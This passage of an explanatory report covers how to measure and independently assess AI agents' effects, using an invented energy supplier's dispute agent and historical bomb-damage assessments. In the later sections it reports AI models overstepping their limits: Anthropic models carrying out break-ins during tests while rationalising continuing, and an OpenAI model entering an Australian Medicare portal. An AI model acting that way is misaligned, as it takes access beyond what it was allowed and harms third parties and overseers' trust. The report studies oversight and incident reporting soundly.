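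The last remedy is to *reward one measure and assess with another*. The supplier can pay for cases closed within five days, which it can count right away, and use its 60-day audit only to decide whether the agent is working. Then nobody earns anything by gaming the audit. The drawback is that the supplier knowingly bases pay on the worse measure, so it has to check whether the two measures diverge, as they did with the new version of the agent. Managers will also be tempted to base pay on the audit because it is the better measure.

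An audit that was kept separate from the reward can become a reward without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose the company offers 20 versions of the agent, all with a true success rate of 77.5%, and the supplier audits 400 disputes from each and keeps the version with the highest score. That version will score about 81% on average, purely by chance. The supplier has used the audit as a reward by choosing a version with it, so it needs to audit a new random sample of that version's disputes to estimate the true success rate.

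## Decide who assesses and when to act on the answer

The supplier's best estimate of its agent's effect comes from cases it has followed for 60 days. Its managers may want to decide sooner, and the people who chose the agent have reason to hope for a particular answer. American commanders faced both problems in 1991, when they had to decide whether bombing had weakened Iraq's army enough for a ground attack.

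### Tanks in the desert

General Schwarzkopf wanted aircraft to destroy about half of Iraq's armour and artillery in and around Kuwait before his troops attacked. Just before the ground war began on 24 February, his headquarters, US Central Command, believed air attacks had destroyed about 1,700 of 4,280 tanks. The CIA could confirm only about a third of those claimed losses.

Central Command and the CIA used different counting rules. Central Command's analysts started from pilots' reports and discounted them, eventually counting one in three of the tanks that A-10 pilots claimed and half of those that F-111 and F-15E crews had recorded on video. This method tends to count too many tanks, because a pilot can claim a decoy or a tank that somebody else has already hit. The CIA's analysts looked for wrecks in satellite images, such as a tank without its turret. That tends to produce too low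 a count, since a bomb can ruin a tank and leave it looking whole from above.

The CIA took the disagreement to the White House, which sided with Schwarzkopf. He later wrote that if he had waited to convince the CIA, he would still have been in Saudi Arabia.

In 1993 the CIA published a fuller study of what had happened to Iraq's equipment:

| | Central Command, February 1991 | CIA study, 1993 |
|---|---|---|
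| Iraqi tanks in the area | 4,280 | 3,475 |
| Destroyed before the ground war | About 1,700 | 1,388 |
| Share destroyed | 40% | 40% |

Central Command overstated the number of tanks destroyed by about 22%, but it had also overestimated how many Iraq had at the start. The two errors cancelled out, so the percentage destroyed, which Schwarzkopf's target depended on, was right by luck. The CIA's wartime count was less than half the later figure. It was closer to a minimum than an estimate, like the four Patriot kills that the General Accounting Office could prove, so reading it as a rival total was a mistake.

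Central Command's estimates were much less accurate for Iraq's best troops, the units most likely to fight. A House of Representatives subcommittee reported in 1993 that the command had claimed 388 tanks destroyed in three Republican Guard divisions, where later analysis of photographs found 166. The discount that was roughly right for the whole army was far too small for these divisions.

The ground war lasted 100 hours, so the decision to attack turned out well. The quick victory doesn't show that the count was accurate, because many Iraqi soldiers had deserted or were ready to surrender, regardless of what had happened to their tanks.

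The Defense Department's 1992 report to Congress called damage assessment in the Gulf War "slow and inadequate". According to Diehl and Sloan (2005), in *Battle Damage Assessment*, the campaigns in Afghanistan and Iraq a decade later drew similar criticism. Some of the causes were mundane. In a 2002 exercise in Korea, two sets of computers used different versions of a message format, so reports of air strikes piled up for 24 hours. The assessment teams also kept receiving untrained people.

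Diehl and Sloan describe a growing temptation to skip the wait for a damage report. As bombs became more accurate, commanders began to accept a computer's prediction instead. An operator does something similar when it relies on an agent's test scores instead of checking its live work. Predictions can be good enough for routine decisions if somebody regularly compares them with checked results, but they can't reveal problems they left out.

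### Buildings and years in Iran

On 22 June 2025, US aircraft and a submarine attacked three Iranian nuclear sites: Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. Within hours President Trump said that Iran's main enrichment facilities were "completely and totally obliterated". The next morning General Dan Caine, the most senior US military officer, said that all three sites had suffered extremely severe damage but that a final assessment would take time.

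Two days after the strikes, CNN and the New York Times reported on an early assessment by the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which estimated that the attack had set Iran's programme back by only a few months. The administration replied that the DIA had low confidence in this estimate. In US intelligence, "low confidence" means the evidence is thin or fragmentary. The estimate could easily have been wrong, but so could a more optimistic one based on the same evidence.

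More statements followed within ten days:

| Source | Damage to the sites | Delay to the programme |
|---|---|---|
| President Trump, 21 June (Washington time) | Obliterated | None given |
| DIA, reported 24 June | Entrances blocked, but underground halls not collapsed | A few months |
| CIA director John Ratcliffe, 25 June | Several key facilities destroyed | Years to rebuild those facilities |
| Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), 29 June | Severe, but not total | Some enrichment possible within months |
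| Pentagon spokesman, 2 July | Destroyed | One to two years |

Separating the two columns removes much of the apparent contradiction. Rebuilding a buried factory may take years, as Ratcliffe said, while installing a few hundred centrifuges elsewhere could take months, as Grossi said. Neither figure is the time Iran would need to make a bomb, which also depends on its stock of enriched uranium. The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60% just before the war. If Iran enriched it further, that would be enough for ten bombs, by the agency's yardstick of about 42 kilograms each.

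The bombs could have wrecked every hall at Fordow without touching uranium that Iran had already moved. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in July, and inspectors left. In November 2025 the agency reported that it still could not verify the stockpile. By then inspectors had returned to some sites in Iran, but not to the three the US had bombed.

A claim of "delay" also depends on what Iran would have done without the strikes. US intelligence had told Congress in March 2025 that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. If Iran's leaders had no plan to build one, the strikes delayed their ability to do so. The attack may also have made them more or less inclined to build one, which can't be determined from photographs of craters.

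Trump had ordered the strikes and already announced their result, so any lower estimate contradicted him. In August, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed the DIA's director, Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse. The Pentagon gave no detailed reason, and nobody has shown that the June estimate caused the dismissal. Still, analysts could reasonably wonder whether they would lose their jobs over an unwelcome estimate.

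### Who ran the bombing survey

The government tried to make the assessors more independent of the air force by creating the United States Strategic Bombing Survey. It set up the survey in November 1944 at President Roosevelt's direction and appointed civilians to lead it. The chairman, Franklin D'Olier, ran the Prudential insurance company, and the directors included the economist John Kenneth Galbraith. Survey teams followed the armies into Germany, where they measured the damage, collected factory records and questioned Albert Speer for days.

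The assessors were closer to the military than the list of directors suggests. About 850 of the Survey's roughly 1,150 posts were for military personnel. The historian Gian Gentile argues that air force officers helped frame the Survey's questions, so it asked how well bombing had worked against Germany's economy and assumed that the economy was the right target. Navy and air force officers also argued over who had done more to defeat Japan, and the Survey published separate accounts from the two sides.

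Gentile's criticism is strongest on the framing. The air force seems less likely to have controlled the answers, since the Survey published its unflattering verdict on the Schweinfurt raids.

Even full access to the enemy's files on what had happened could not firmly establish what Japan's leaders would have done in other circumstances. In 1946 the Survey concluded that Japan would have surrendered before the end of 1945 even without the atomic bombs, a Soviet attack or an invasion. Historians still dispute this, partly because the Japanese officials whom the Survey interviewed disagreed with one another.

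### Four possible assessors

Each possible assessor of an AI agent sees only some of the evidence and has its own interest in the result. None has the Survey's access, which depended on Germany's defeat.

| Assessor | What it can see | What it gains from a good result |
|---|---|---|
| Operator, such as the supplier | Its own ledger, customers and complaints | Savings, and credit for the managers who chose the agent |
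| Developer | How it trained the model, its own tests, and activity across many clients where contracts allow | Sales and investment |
| Outside investigator | Whatever the company agrees to show | Perhaps a fee, and an invitation to return |
| Regulator | Whatever the law lets it demand, often only after something has gone wrong | No sales, but evidence that its rules work |

The operator is usually best placed to measure effects, because it holds the records of what happened to customers. But it can't tell whether the same fault has appeared at other companies. The developer may be able to, but it rarely knows whether a bill proved correct two months later. Srikumar and Nguyen argue in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (2026) that even a bank willing to pay for full logging would find its agents' data spread among several organisations that don't share it.

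An operator can reduce its own bias with little effort. At the supplier, the complaints department could draw the audit sample, and the managers who bought the agent could stay out of the grading.

### The investigator needs permission

Developers have recently begun to invite outsiders to investigate incidents. Anthropic signed an agreement for METR to investigate the break-ins that Anthropic's models had carried out during tests. Anthropic says that METR may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and that Anthropic employees may share confidential information with METR's investigators. The first term is eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it.

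Anthropic's account had already shown why it helps to review an assessment. In July, Anthropic presented its findings as its current understanding and described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. By September, it had rerun parts of the incidents with altered evidence. Clearer evidence that the internet was real did not meaningfully change what Claude Mythos 5 did, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic withdrew its earlier explanation and concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing.

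Publishing early was probably right, since the affected organisations needed to know. The error was to include a confident explanation of the cause, because establishing the cause took much longer than establishing that the break-ins had happened.

The US congressman Greg Casar (2026) asked Anthropic for the logs in August and did not get them. Anthropic had given an assurance that the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the incidents, and Casar complained in September that nobody outside the company could test this. METR's access may partly address that complaint. On 23 November, METR's *Updates* page listed no report on the incidents, although the page doesn't include all of METR's work.

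Access is also less useful to everyone else if the investigator can't publish its findings. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a separate assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, gives the main conclusions but says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had secured the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence, so readers know how much they have to take on trust.

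A committee of British MPs asked for the full text of METR's report. White (2026) refused on Anthropic's behalf in a letter of 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, because the missing material could help competitors. White accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day that the case against publishing the material did not justify withholding it from a committee that would keep it confidential, and asked for a copy by 11 December. Sharing it in confidence seems a sensible compromise, because competitors would learn nothing and a second reader could check whether the evidence supports the conclusions.

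Review terms vary a good deal, even between the same two organisations. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's own report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, but a company with a veto may never need to use it if reviewers avoid saying what would provoke it. Companies can also decline a review. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic did not submit its latest model to a British government institute for testing.

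Readers of an "independent" assessment should find out which records the investigators saw, who could block publication, and who chose the questions. Gentile's criticism of the Survey was about who chose its questions.

### An email to a public inbox

The organisation that suffers the effect may be the last to hear of it. On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI model got into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) pieces together what happened next:

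| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 June | The model gains access |
| Mid-August | OpenAI finds the activity in a review of earlier training and tests |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency responsible |
| 11 September | Somebody reads the email |
| 15 September | The agency tells Australia's cyber security authorities |
| 22 September | The agency first asks OpenAI for details |

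The government announced the breach soon afterwards. Of the 84 days before the email, OpenAI spent about 58 unaware of the breach and about 26 investigating it without telling the agency. OpenAI said it had wanted to send a full account and should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Anthropic had made the opposite mistake in July. The agency then took 12 days to ask OpenAI its first question, so a faster warning would have helped only if somebody had been ready to act on it.

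The effects were still uncertain when the news came out. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported that the model had reached non-public files as well as public ones. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that it might have compromised three other government systems. *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (SBS News, 2026) quoted Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying that "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage". His wording was careful because it claimed no more than investigators had found so far.

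An early warning needs only the confirmed facts and a date for the next report. In August, OpenAI could have told the agency that a model had entered its system on 18 June, that OpenAI did not yet know which files were involved, and when it would write again.

### What European law requires

Few countries oblige a company to send such a warning about an AI agent. When the chair of a House of Commons committee wrote to Britain's AI minister in September, she had to ask what reporting requirements existed. (The letter is *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026).)

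The European Union's AI Act contains such duties. The provider of a "high-risk" system must have a post-market monitoring plan and collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use. The provider must also report serious incidents to a national authority, normally within 15 days of learning of them. The limit is ten days for a death and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Serious incidents also include serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

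The EU has postponed the high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 for systems used in listed areas such as education and justice, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents since August 2025.

In *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt argue that the Act suits agents badly. Many agents don't count as high-risk. An EU version of the invented supplier's agent probably wouldn't, because settling bills is not one of the listed uses and doesn't affect the safety of the electricity network. The Act also measures performance by qualities such as accuracy and robustness, and is based on the assumption that a system's risks stay fairly stable after launch. Responsibility for an agent may be divided among the company that trained the model, the one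 that built the agent and the one that uses it. Regulators, meanwhile, check only occasionally.

Gardhouse and colleagues begin with an agent that Anthropic used to run an office vending machine. It sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to anyone who pressed for them. A later version at the Wall Street Journal lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation. No single sale was a serious incident, so a rule that requires reporting only serious incidents can miss the total loss. Incident databases can miss it too, and an accuracy score doesn't show who bore it.

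The Act's definition of a serious incident includes harm that a system causes indirectly, so it does cover some effects, and a duty to report every small effect would overwhelm regulators. The Act's reporting deadline is weaker because it runs from when the provider learns of the incident. In the Medicare breach, as with the false tip to the Philadelphia police, a deadline could have shortened only the wait after discovery. If a 15-day limit had applied to the breach, and OpenAI had learned of it on 15 August, the agency would have heard by 30 August, 11 days earlier than it did. A company that looks less carefully learns of incidents later, which pushes back its deadline, so a reporting deadline needs to come with a duty to search for incidents.

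### When to wait, expand or stop

The supplier must now decide whether to use its agent in a second region, which also has 10,000 disputes a month. Suppose the expansion would cost £10,000 a month, and each additional lasting resolution would save £25 in staff time and repeat complaints. The expansion would break even at 400 additional lasting resolutions a month, which means the agent's rate of lasting resolution would have to be 4 percentage points higher than the staff's.

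The estimated gain is 7.5 points, but the 95% interval runs from 2.5 to 12.5, so the true gain could be above or below 4.

| True gain | Additional resolutions a month | Monthly result after costs |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 points | 250 | £3,750 loss |
| 4 points | 400 | £0 |
| 7.5 points | 750 | £8,750 gain |
| 12.5 points | 1,250 | £21,250 gain |

If the supplier had no view beforehand about the size of the gain, the chance that it exceeds 4 points would be about 92%, given these data. Waiting for more certainty would also cost money. Halving the width of the interval takes about four times the data, or 1,600 checked disputes from the agent and 4,000 from the staff. The staff get only 1,000 a month, so the supplier would need three more months of disputes and then another 60 days of follow-up. If the gain is 7.5 points, the supplier would give up about £44,000 over those five months.

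It can get part of the way faster by checking more of the agent's existing cases. With 3,000 of them instead of 400, the margin would fall from 5 points to 3.2. If the estimate stayed at 7.5, the interval would start at 4.3, just above the break-even point. (The estimate may well move, which is the reason for collecting more data.)

If only money were at stake, the supplier could reasonably expand now, because it could reverse the decision after a few bad months. But the agent may also be causing about 50 wrongful disconnections per 10,000 disputes, and the supplier doesn't know whether the staff cause fewer. Reversing the decision later wouldn't undo the harm to a family that had spent a week without electricity. The supplier should bar disconnections for 60 days after the agent closes a case, in both regions, and have a person check each account before the bar ends. This would delay collecting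 some genuine debts, but it would give the supplier time to find mistakes before they leave a household without power.

With that protection in place, a partial expansion makes sense. The agent takes a random 3,000 of the new region's disputes each month and the staff keep 7,000. After one month and the 60-day wait, the supplier checks 1,500 from each group, which gives a margin of about 3.1 points. If the gain is again 7.5 points, the interval will run from 4.4 to 10.6. This result would also come from the new region itself, where the meters and customers may be different.

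The supplier should write down what it will do before the results arrive:

| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| The whole interval is above 4 points, and serious harm is within the limit set beforehand | Expand fully |
| The interval includes 4, and the supplier can undo any likely mistake | Expand in part, with a random comparison group |
| The interval includes 4, and a likely mistake would be permanent | Wait, and collect the data that could change the decision |
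| The whole interval is below 4 | Don't expand |
| The whole interval is below zero, or serious harm exceeds the limit | Stop the agent, including in the first region |

The supplier shouldn't wait for a 95% interval before enforcing the limit on serious harm. If three families report in one week that the agent has cut off their electricity over debts they never owed, the supplier should suspend the agent's authority to close such cases that day and investigate afterwards. A needless suspension takes up a few days of staff time.

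The supplier also has to set in advance the dates on which it will check the results. If it checks every week and expands the first time the interval clears 4, it is more likely to expand because of a chance result. Checking accumulating data five times raises a 5% risk of a false alarm to about 14%.

Waiting is worthwhile only if some possible result would change the decision. Suppose the second region's gain is estimated at 5 points, with an interval from about 1.9 to 8.1. The supplier could spend months finding out whether the true gain is above 4 points, but a gain of 5 points is worth only £2,500 a month after costs, and a gain of 3 points would lose the same amount. If the extra audits cost more than that, the supplier should stop measuring the gain so closely and have the auditors work on the disconnections instead.
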